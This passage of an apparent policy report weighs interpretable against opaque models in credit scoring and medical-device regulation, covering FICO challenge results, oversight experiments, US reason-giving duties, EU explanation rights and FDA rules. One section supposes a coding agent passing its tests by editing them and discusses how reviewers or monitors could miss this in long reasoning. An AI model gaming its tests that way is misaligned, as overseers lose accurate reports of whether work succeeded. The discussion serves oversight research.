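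The 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge tested a similar claim. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 features. According to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain how it worked, but one team, from Duke University, submitted a fully interpretable model instead. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) explains that the team chose this approach because each feature already had a clear meaning, so it expected most algorithms to perform about equally well.

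Duke's model sorts the features into ten groups, such as delinquency and the age of the applicant's accounts, then calculates a risk for each group and combines the results. The team also required some features to affect risk in only one direction, so that a longer credit history, for instance, could not raise an applicant's predicted risk. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports that this model had slightly higher average scores than every alternative the team tried. Its lead over random forests, boosted trees and some of the neural networks was statistically significant.

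The test also showed that data preparation strongly affects performance. The Duke team had converted each feature into yes-or-no questions about ranges of values. Every method did better with the converted features, and once they all used them, they performed almost equally. Preparation also mattered in the pneumonia data, where the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues replaced continuous values such as age with bands that doctors had chosen. That drop was most of the model's lead over logistic regression, which had used those bands all along. An interpretable model can therefore appear less accurate because its inputs were poorly prepared.

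FICO gave the Duke team a special award. It scored entries on how useful their explanations were to a data scientist and how long the explanations took to read, so the award is not evidence of the model's accuracy. Interpretability also did not guarantee a good model. Another solution to the challenge, which used a few yes-or-no rules, ranked applicants less well than Duke's model.

Rudin proposes a rule based on this kind of evidence: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She accepts that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, but considers a flawed model worse than this extra work in a high-stakes setting.

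Babic and Cohen (2023) agree with Rudin that post hoc explanations are a poor substitute for interpretable models, calling them "fool's gold". But they argue that choosing an interpretable model sometimes does mean accepting lower accuracy, in medicine and elsewhere, and that it is better to acknowledge this openly. Rudin's stricter rule doesn't cover such cases because it applies only when performance is equal.

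Whether two models perform equally well can depend on the measure used. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained seven kinds of model on two public-policy tasks: identifying Portuguese students likely to fail, and identifying houses in King County, Washington, worth at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect them. On both tasks, the best opaque model and the best interpretable model differed by less than one percentage point in overall accuracy.

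But assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the relevant measure was how often a model was right about the quarter it ranked highest. The best opaque model scored 85% and the best interpretable one 78%, so with the opaque model assessors would visit seven more houses above the threshold in every 100 inspections. A deployment rule that compared the models on overall accuracy would not have shown this difference. On the student data, the best models of each type tied at 77%.

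### Newer models for tables

A new kind of opaque model has appeared since these studies. Tabular foundation models, such as the TabPFN series, are neural networks that developers train in advance on a large collection of mostly synthetic tables. A bank can give such a model its past loans and their outcomes, along with a new application, and get a prediction without training its own model.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, while CatBoost, the best boosted-tree method, averaged 0.750. The advantage was small but consistent, and larger when there were few borrowers or defaults.

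Logistic regression is the more relevant comparison here, because CatBoost is also opaque. The researchers included logistic regression in two further tests, in which they shrank the datasets or removed defaulters. They left every method at its default settings in both tests.

| Test | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 borrowers | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
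| 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

Logistic regression trailed TabPFN-3 by 0.027 to 0.067, a larger gap than on the pneumonia data. These results show that a lender now loses some accuracy by using plain logistic regression. Baesens and colleagues did not test a generalised additive model, so their results do not show that the best interpretable model would also be less accurate.

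Logistic regression was better at predicting the overall default rate. On average, its prediction was within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, or 142 unexpected defaults per 10,000 loans. Lenders can often correct this error afterwards, and it matters little if they only rank applicants. It matters more to a bank that uses the raw predictions to decide how much money to hold against losses.

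Other comparisons also put the foundation models ahead of boosted trees on average. *TabTune* (2025) reports a typical advantage of two to four percentage points of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored 0.854 across 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. Results on medical data are mixed, so a hospital would have to compare the models on its own patients. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead of XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease, but behind on two large intensive-care datasets, where it scored 0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792.

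It may be possible to make part of a foundation model easier to inspect with little loss of performance. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the final layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. Their version performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards a prediction. However, the earlier layers still determine which borrowers count as similar, and nobody can express what those layers do as a readable rule. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports some interpretable structure inside TabPFN, but such research is at an early stage.

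### Images and language

Opaque models clearly outperform interpretable ones on images and text. Baesens and colleagues describe deep learning as the uncontested state of the art in both fields, and Rudin accepts that it has brought major performance gains in computer vision. Her argument about tables depends on the columns already being meaningful. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a model has to construct its own features from millions of pixels, and people find these features hard to interpret.

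Opaque image models can also learn to use irrelevant details. Rudin describes a neural network that used the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of X-ray machine and was unrelated to the patient's condition. She believes developers can make image models interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy, such as by having a model compare new images with earlier cases. That would show part of the model's reasoning, but the model would still be less readable than a scorecard.

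### Whether people catch more errors

The pneumonia researchers caught the asthma rule because they were experts studying a whole model before anyone used it. People who use a model to make decisions usually see one case at a time. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether transparency helps in that situation, using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

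Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. In each group, some could see how much each feature added to the price, while the rest saw the model as a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and almost always the same predictions, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers had presented the model.

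The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. This apartment tested whether people would notice the mistake. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who could see inside the model stayed closer to its inflated price than people with the black box did. A second experiment, with prices nearer the national average, gave the same result. People who saw the transparent two-feature model were best at guessing their model's predictions, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did.

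In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and transparency no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. The researchers suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants about it. Transparency again made people worse at correcting the model if they had not been warned, but made no significant difference among those who had.

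The participants were members of the public working with one simple model, so doctors or loan officers might do better. Transparency did help the researchers, who knew which apartments would fool the model because they could read its weight on bathrooms. They note that finding such cases would have been harder with a black box. Like the pneumonia team, they found the fault by studying the model in advance. A rule that requires an interpretable model should therefore also require someone to examine it before deployment, because giving it to the people who make daily decisions may not be enough.

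Bell and colleagues also ran user studies in which 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property tried to predict a model's output and identify its most important feature. On average, participants did no better with interpretable models than with opaque ones, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. Many who were shown a decision tree assumed that the top feature was the most important, even when it was not.

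These results are weaker evidence about oversight. All participants received a list of the features that mattered most to the model, which made the black boxes less opaque, and the question about the most important feature confused some of them. Neither task asked people to find a mistake, and someone can predict a model's output perfectly without noticing that it is wrong.

Bell and colleagues showed some participants an opaque model with SHAP, a common post hoc explanation method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. People predicted the model's output best with these explanations in the housing study, but did best with the opaque model alone in the education study. An explanation that helps users in one setting may therefore not help in another.

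Explanations can also mislead experts. ProPublica, an American news organisation, investigated COMPAS by building a simple model of its scores. Because the simple model depended on race, ProPublica claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that this does not follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. COMPAS may or may not be fair, but a model that closely imitates its scores cannot show how COMPAS calculates them.

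Rudin gives another example from image recognition, where a common type of explanation highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the model. For one photograph of a dog, the highlighted areas were almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the explanation for the correct label might think that the model had recognised the dog for good reasons.

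### Systems with no interpretable equivalent

Rudin's stricter rule would never apply to a coding agent, because no interpretable model, such as a scorecard, can match its performance. Her weaker proposal is easier to adapt. It could require a developer that wants to release a less monitorable agent to report how well its most monitorable alternative performs on the same work. Bell and colleagues' housing result suggests that the report should use the measure that matters to the customer, since an overall average can hide a difference in either direction.

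The pneumonia case gives a reason to want such an alternative even if the stronger system scores higher. A model can score well because of a fault when the test data contain the same flaw as the training data. Similarly, a coding agent graded on whether its software passes a set of tests could score well by editing the tests, but a person reading its reasoning might see the problem.

A weaker system can also expose a fault that a stronger one shares. The rule learner was less accurate than the neural networks, but its rules showed the researchers a pattern that both had probably learned from the same data. Similarly, a small model's written reasoning might reveal that an agent can pass by editing the tests. The larger model might not do this, but its developer would know to check.

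The ability to make repairs is much harder to carry over to agents. A doctor who redraws the asthma graph changes every later prediction in a known way. Deleting a sentence from an agent's chain of thought might change what it does on that task, but the model's parameters stay the same, so the fault can recur on the next task.

The apartment experiments suggest that more reasoning text does not always improve human oversight. A reviewer reading twenty pages may miss the one strange command, just as the participants missed the extra bathrooms. The remedies that worked with apartments would be easy to try with agents. Reviewers could judge the proposed action before reading the agent's reasoning, or a separate program could point out unusual steps. Information overload may affect automated monitors differently, so developers would have to test them separately from human monitors.

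## What credit-scoring law demands of opaque models

American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing a loan since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. These reasons may be only a few words long, far less than the twenty pages of reasoning that a reviewer of an AI agent may have to read. The duty applies whether the lender relies on a loan officer's judgement, a points-based scorecard or a neural network. It is a useful precedent for deployment rules because it leaves the choice of model to the lender but sets a condition that an opaque model must meet.

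### The American duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the regulation and an official commentary on it. Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or explain how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit.

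A lender cannot reply only that the applicant's score was too low or that the application broke an internal policy. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The CFPB says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently.

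The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that relied on a credit report to disclose this, along with any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if one is the number of recent credit enquiries). These factors explain the credit bureau's score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, so disclosing them does not satisfy ECOA. The FCRA duty extends beyond lenders to anyone who acts against a person because of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers (Federal Register, 2024).

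### How a scorecard produces reasons

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four factors and requires 150 points out of a possible 220. One applicant gets 95.

| Factor | Applicant's record | Points (maximum) | Points below narrow passes | Points below all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past two years | One | 50 (80) | 8 | 21 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 85% | 10 (60) | 28 | 35 |
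| Age of oldest account | Two years | 15 (50) | 17 | 19 |
| Credit applications, past six months | Two | 20 (30) | 4 | 5 |
| Total | | 95 (220) | 57 | 80 |

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed or the average among everyone who applied. If those who only just passed averaged 38 points for their use of credit, this applicant's 10 points are 28 short. The lender then gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as its reasons.

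If the lender gives two reasons, comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed produces "share of credit limits in use" and "age of oldest account". Comparing the applicant with all applicants replaces the age of the account with missed payments. Both methods are acceptable, yet they lead to different notices, even though anyone can read this scorecard in full. An interpretable model therefore does not always have one correct list of main reasons.

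The applicant also can't tell from the notice how to get approved. Cutting credit use below 30% of the limits might earn the full 60 points, but the total would be 145, five short of approval. Making no new applications for six months would add ten more, for a total of 155. Neither version of the notice mentions applications, because the applicant lost the fewest points on that factor.

### Deriving reasons from a machine-learning model

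*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes machine learning as a viable challenger to traditional credit models and says it can learn interactions between factors automatically. Those interactions make the reasons for a decision harder to derive. In boosted trees or a neural network, a factor has no fixed number of points because its effect can depend on the applicant's other details, so the lender needs a separate calculation to rank the factors.

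Suppose a model predicts a 4% risk of default for an applicant with low card use, no missed payments and an old account. Having a new account adds six percentage points. High card use and a recent missed payment add nothing separately, but ten points together. An applicant with all three therefore has a predicted risk of 20%, and the lender refuses anyone above 12%.

The lender could replace each problem in turn with its safer alternative and see how far the risk falls. It could also calculate Shapley values, which underlie the SHAP method that Bell and colleagues tested, by adding the problems in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes to the risk.

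| Problem | Fall in risk when replaced (percentage points) | Shapley value (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| High card use | 10 | 5 |
| Recent missed payment | 10 | 5 |
| New account | 6 | 6 |

Replacement ranks the new account last and the Shapley calculation ranks it first, though neither contains an arithmetic error. The two differ because replacement assigns the whole ten-point interaction to each of card use and the missed payment, while the Shapley calculation splits it between them. A lender that gave only the top Shapley reason would send an unhelpful notice, because with an older account the applicant's risk would still be 14%, which is too high. Fixing either of the other problems would lower it to 10% and secure the loan.

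On a scorecard, the two calculations would agree if they used the same comparison applicant, because a scorecard adds up the points for each factor. The methods in the CFPB's commentary assume that every factor has its own score. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar, but that is hard to judge for a model that doesn't score factors separately.

Lenders can make the reasons they give for refusing credit more dependable by putting monotonic constraints on the model, which let the predicted risk move in only one direction as a factor increases and everything else stays the same. The Duke team used such constraints in the FICO challenge. Without them, a model trained on few people with exactly five recent credit applications might learn that they are safer than people with four. If the lender then cited four applications as a reason for refusing someone,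 that person could improve their score by applying for another card.

In boosted trees, the training program can enforce the constraint by rejecting any split that would give people with more applications a lower risk. It also limits later splits so they cannot reverse the order. The constraint fixes the direction of a factor's effect but not its size, so it does not determine which reasons matter most. In the three-problem model, no problem ever lowers the risk, so the model already satisfies such constraints, yet the two rankings still disagree.

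A constraint that stopped asthma from lowering the predicted risk of death would have prevented the dangerous rule in the pneumonia study. But to add such a constraint, the developer has to suspect the fault already or have a general reason to expect the factor to work in one direction.

### Testing the explanation tools

Lenders can buy software that produces these rankings. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and two Stanford researchers tested such software. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports the empirical results. Blattner and Spiess also worked on the formal comparison of audits and simple models.

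The researchers built a range of underwriting models for the study so that they could examine the models directly as well as through diagnostic tools. According to FinRegLab, they then applied tools from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, along with several open-source tools. In one test, they used different tools to answer the same question about the same model and compared the results.

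Comparing tools is a sensible first check, because a notice should not depend on which company's software the lender bought. But tools can disagree without any of them being faulty, as the replacement and Shapley rankings show, and two tools that agree may both rely on the same unsuitable comparison group. A lender can also test a tool by changing the factors it names and seeing how the model responds. This only requires running the model, so it works even when nobody can read the model's rule.

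The study also examined ways to reduce unfair differences between groups. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a shorter paper drawn from it, reports that automated searches through alternative models can improve measures of fairness. A lender can compare the resulting models by their effects on different groups without needing to examine how each one works.

### The CFPB's circulars and their withdrawal

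The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) bars lenders from using complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give the specific and accurate reasons the law requires. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence.

In a note to the circular, the CFPB pointed out that post hoc explanations only approximate the model. It said lenders must still be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. The CFPB did not ban post hoc explanations, but it left lenders to show that they were accurate.

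The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that lenders could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in the regulation's sample forms if those reasons did not accurately and specifically identify why they had refused the applicant. For example, a lender whose model relied on spending patterns could not tick the closest item on the list.

The law firm Covington objected in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that the CFPB had gone beyond existing law without consulting the public, and had created uncertainty instead of resolving it. The objection has some force where the circular calls for specific reasons, because the regulation's commentary lets lenders name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision. It is weaker against the circular's basic point about checklists, because under the regulation's appendix,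 ticking the closest item was already not enough if the lender did not use that factor.

Neither circular remains in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It gave general reasons, including a policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on firms. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but planned not to enforce the guidance while reviewing it. The CFPB's web page for the 2023 circular now has only a note that its content has been archived.

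The withdrawal did not change the duty itself. The National Consumer Law Center, an American consumer group, explains that it left the statutes, regulations and official interpretations unchanged, and that the notice did not criticise the reasoning in any particular document (NCLC 2025). A refused applicant can still argue in court that a lender gave inaccurate reasons, and Regulation B still makes no exception for complexity. Lenders face less pressure from the CFPB, which announced in the same notice that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require.

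### What changed for American lenders in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendment removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The document lists no change to the duty to tell applicants why they were refused.

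These changes took effect on 21 July. The final brief in a court challenge to them is due in January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). One plaintiff is SolasAI, whose software was among the tools in the FinRegLab study. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed in October.

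Removing the effects test matters for opaque models because an auditor can measure a gap in approval rates without inspecting the model, but can rarely find intent to discriminate inside it. Unless a court restores the test, lenders have less reason under federal credit law to look for such gaps. Individual notices cannot replace such an audit, because one applicant's list of reasons does not show how the model treats a whole group. In May the CFPB also dropped denial reasons from the data it collects on small-business loans, so it will have less evidence for comparing lenders' reasons in bulk.

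Bank supervisors worry instead that a bad model could lose the bank money. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on this risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* treats complexity as one thing that makes a model riskier, and recommends more rigorous testing for models that are complex or important to the bank. To check a model's design, a bank may examine the theory behind it. Where that is impractical, the bank may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.

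The guidance is also non-binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. It would therefore not cover a large language model used to assess loans, but the bank would still have to give refused applicants accurate reasons.

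*Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that in November the advocacy group Better Markets criticised a newer OCC AI framework for ignoring the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason.

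Better Markets wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. ECOA already gives refused applicants a right to reasons, so the audits would be the more important addition. Applicants can't check for themselves whether the reasons in a notice are the ones the model used.

### European rights to an explanation

European law requires more than a list of factors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarised in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), settled how this applies to credit scores.

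The SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in the lender's decision. A credit agency can therefore be subject to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions even when the lender sends the refusal.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile operator that refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to learn which of her personal data had been used and how, through an explanation that let her understand and challenge the decision. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet this standard.

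The court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. The scorecard applicant could be told that using less than 30% of their credit limits and making no recent applications would have raised the score from 95 to 155, enough to pass. This is more useful than the American notice, and a lender with an opaque model could also produce it by rerunning the model with changed inputs. The lender would still have to choose which of many possible changes to describe.

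Companies cannot refuse an explanation simply by calling their model a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the individual may see. This lets someone outside the company examine the model, which an American notice does not do.

Since 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has let applicants ask for a clear explanation, human intervention and a review when a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. These rights apply even when the assessment is only partly automated, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the model's answer.

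The AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, but it does not ban opaque models for credit scoring. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that harms them and of the decision's main elements. The Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties on such systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those duties until December 2027 at the latest. Rights under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive do not depend on that timetable.

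### When accurate reasons are useless

A lender can meet these duties without helping the applicant understand the decision. For example, the CFPB's commentary says a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was an actual reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. SmarterArticles calls the European version of this problem the hollow explanation, which is technically correct and legally defensible but almost useless to the person who gets it. It also cites German research showing that the most popular explanation methods cannot establish whether a decision was wrong.

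The scorecard example supports the objection, because an applicant who fixed the main stated problem would still be refused. An explanation can also be accurate when the model is wrong. In the pneumonia study, for example, it would have been accurate to cite asthma as the reason for a low predicted risk.

The CFPB's 2022 circular sets out why Congress and the courts thought lenders should have to give reasons when they refuse credit. One purpose is to discourage discrimination, since lenders who know they must explain their decisions have to consider how the explanation will look. This can work even if the applicant ignores the explanation. Another is to let people correct mistakes. Someone refused for "missed payments" who has never missed one can tell that something is wrong without understanding the model.

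A bare list of factors serves the second purpose poorly if the applicant cannot see the data behind it. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct inaccuracies (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). For simple factual errors, this may help applicants more than a better explanation of the model.

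Even if the reply is right, a counterfactual is a better guide to getting approved than the stated reasons are, and the reasons do not show whether the model is sound. A refusal notice lists only factors that counted against the applicant. If a model wrongly treats some factor as a sign of safety, as the pneumonia models did with asthma, the mistake leads to approvals and never appears in a notice. To find it, someone has to examine the whole model or check how the approved loans turn out.

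### How the duty affects the choice of model

None of these laws requires a lender to use an interpretable model, but a lender that must give accurate reasons for every refusal has to budget for producing and checking them. With a scorecard this cost is small, and the CFPB's commentary describes how to do it. With an opaque model, the lender has to choose an explanation method, test it and defend it if challenged. The duty therefore favours the simpler model when the two perform about equally well, but a lender can still justify the complex one when its advantage covers the extra cost.

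The market for diagnostic tools suggests that some lenders have responded by making complex models easier to explain. Monotonic constraints also let a lender keep boosted trees while ruling out the reasons hardest to defend. This evidence shows that the duty to give reasons shapes how lenders build models, but not how many lenders chose a weaker model because of it.

The duty would be harder to meet with a reasoning model that assessed loan applications and wrote out its reasons for each refusal. Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe the factors actually considered, which is close to the definition of faithfulness, so good monitorability would not be enough. Because nobody can measure faithfulness directly, a lender would struggle to prove that the stated reasons were accurate.

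A lender could avoid much of this difficulty by using a language model only to extract income and payment records from an applicant's documents, and a scorecard to make the decision. Under the CFPB's commentary on systems that combine scoring with human judgement, the reasons for a denial come from whichever part the applicant failed. If the same approach applied here, the reasons would come from the scorecard. The language model might still misread a payslip, but the applicant would have a fair chance of noticing the error if the lender also disclosed the income figure it had used.

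## How medical-device regulation treats opaque software

An American hospital can use a neural network to read brain scans even if nobody can explain how it reaches its answers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, mainly wants evidence that the software performs well. It has no general rule that a model must be interpretable, and no equivalent of a lender's duty to give reasons. But a 2016 law exempts some software from device regulation, and so from FDA review, if doctors can check the basis for its recommendations themselves.

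### How the FDA judges an AI device

The FDA starts with a product's intended use, meaning what the manufacturer sells it to do, for which patients and for which users. The intended use and its risks determine the device's class. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises Class I as low risk, Class II as moderate risk and Class III as high risk.

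Most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. High-risk devices normally need premarket approval, which requires evidence of the device's own safety and effectiveness. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025 had gone through 510(k).

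Suppose a company wants to use a neural network instead of hand-written rules to spot bleeding on brain scans. It can run the network on scans that experts have labelled, then report the network's sensitivity (the share of bleeds it finds) and specificity (the share of bleed-free scans it leaves unflagged). The FDA can ask whether the scans came from several hospitals and whether the company kept them out of training, but the company does not have to explain how the network recognises a bleed.

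This evidence is often thin. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers had tested only 3 of 1,357 cleared AI devices for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Equivalence to an older device does not prove that finding more bleeds helps patients, though it should. Standards could also slip from one comparison to the next. If reviewers accepted five devices in a row that each found two percentage points fewer bleeds than the one before, the last would find ten points fewer than the original.

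### The exemption for software a doctor can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
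- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them.

Software that reads mammograms remains a device under FDA control because it analyses medical images, however clear its explanations are. Software that advises patients instead of professionals also remains a device.

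Only the condition about independent review favours legible software. To meet it, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers identify the information the software uses and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. Doctors should be able to judge whether the data come from patients like their own. The software should also point out missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. These recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software too. The FDA advises developers to put the most relevant information first, because too much information can overload the reader.

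One of the FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The label states the program's purpose and intended users, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still classifies the program as a device because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it uses or which variables most influenced its advice. The developer also gives too little detail about the training and validation data for a doctor to judge whether the results would apply elsewhere.

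The developer might be able to fix all of this without making the model interpretable. The guidance allows a developer to describe the method as machine learning, and it does not require that doctors be able to recalculate the output. A developer could disclose the inputs and the data, then use a post hoc explanation to list the most influential variables. The guidance does not include a test of whether that list is accurate, and in lending, two defensible explanation methods can rank the same factors in opposite orders. A company can therefore qualify for the lighter burden with a well-documented opaque model as well as with an interpretable one.

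Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for the exemption, because the FDA thinks doctors have too little time to review the basis for a recommendation. It worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which may lead a doctor to follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA's only support is a 2004 aeronautics paper. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer some newer support, since people who could see inside a model still followed its mistakes. But those people were under no time pressure, so the finding also casts doubt on the exemption for unhurried decisions.

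That doubt matters because the FDA does not review exempt software before it reaches hospitals, leaving the doctor as the main safeguard. Relying on the doctor is reasonable for a program that warns of a drug interaction and links to the drug's official label, which the doctor can read. It is riskier for a program that combines forty test results into one score, because the doctor can see the results but may not know whether the program weighted them sensibly.

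### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its earlier guidance on the exemption in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics argued the guidance added conditions Congress had not written. The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new text on 29 January with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner at the time said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

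To avoid device regulation under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer a doctor more than one option. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also accepts some risk scores. The FDA's examples show that small changes to a product can still put it back under regulation.

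| What the software does | FDA does not plan to enforce device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts heart attacks and similar events | Estimates future risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic | Uses symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
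| Directs patients with back pain | Suggests a care pathway for chronic pain | Suggests a pathway for acute pain after an injury |
| Estimates risk around a lung transplant | Predicts deaths and complications at 90 days and one year, for planning | Predicts deaths in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

The revision left the condition about independent review largely intact. That condition now matters more, because a doctor who receives one possible treatment instead of three can accept it without having to choose.

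The exemption gives developers a reason to choose a more legible design even if it performs slightly worse, because they avoid the cost and delay of a submission. It is hard to know how often this happens, since makers of exempt software do not have to seek clearance. The incentive is absent for software that reads images, where opaque models have their clearest advantage.

### Checking updates instead of understanding them

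When manufacturers retrain a model, they may be unable to say exactly how its decisions have changed. For years they avoided this difficulty by selling "locked" models, which cannot change over time, according to Healthcare Dive. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers get future updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

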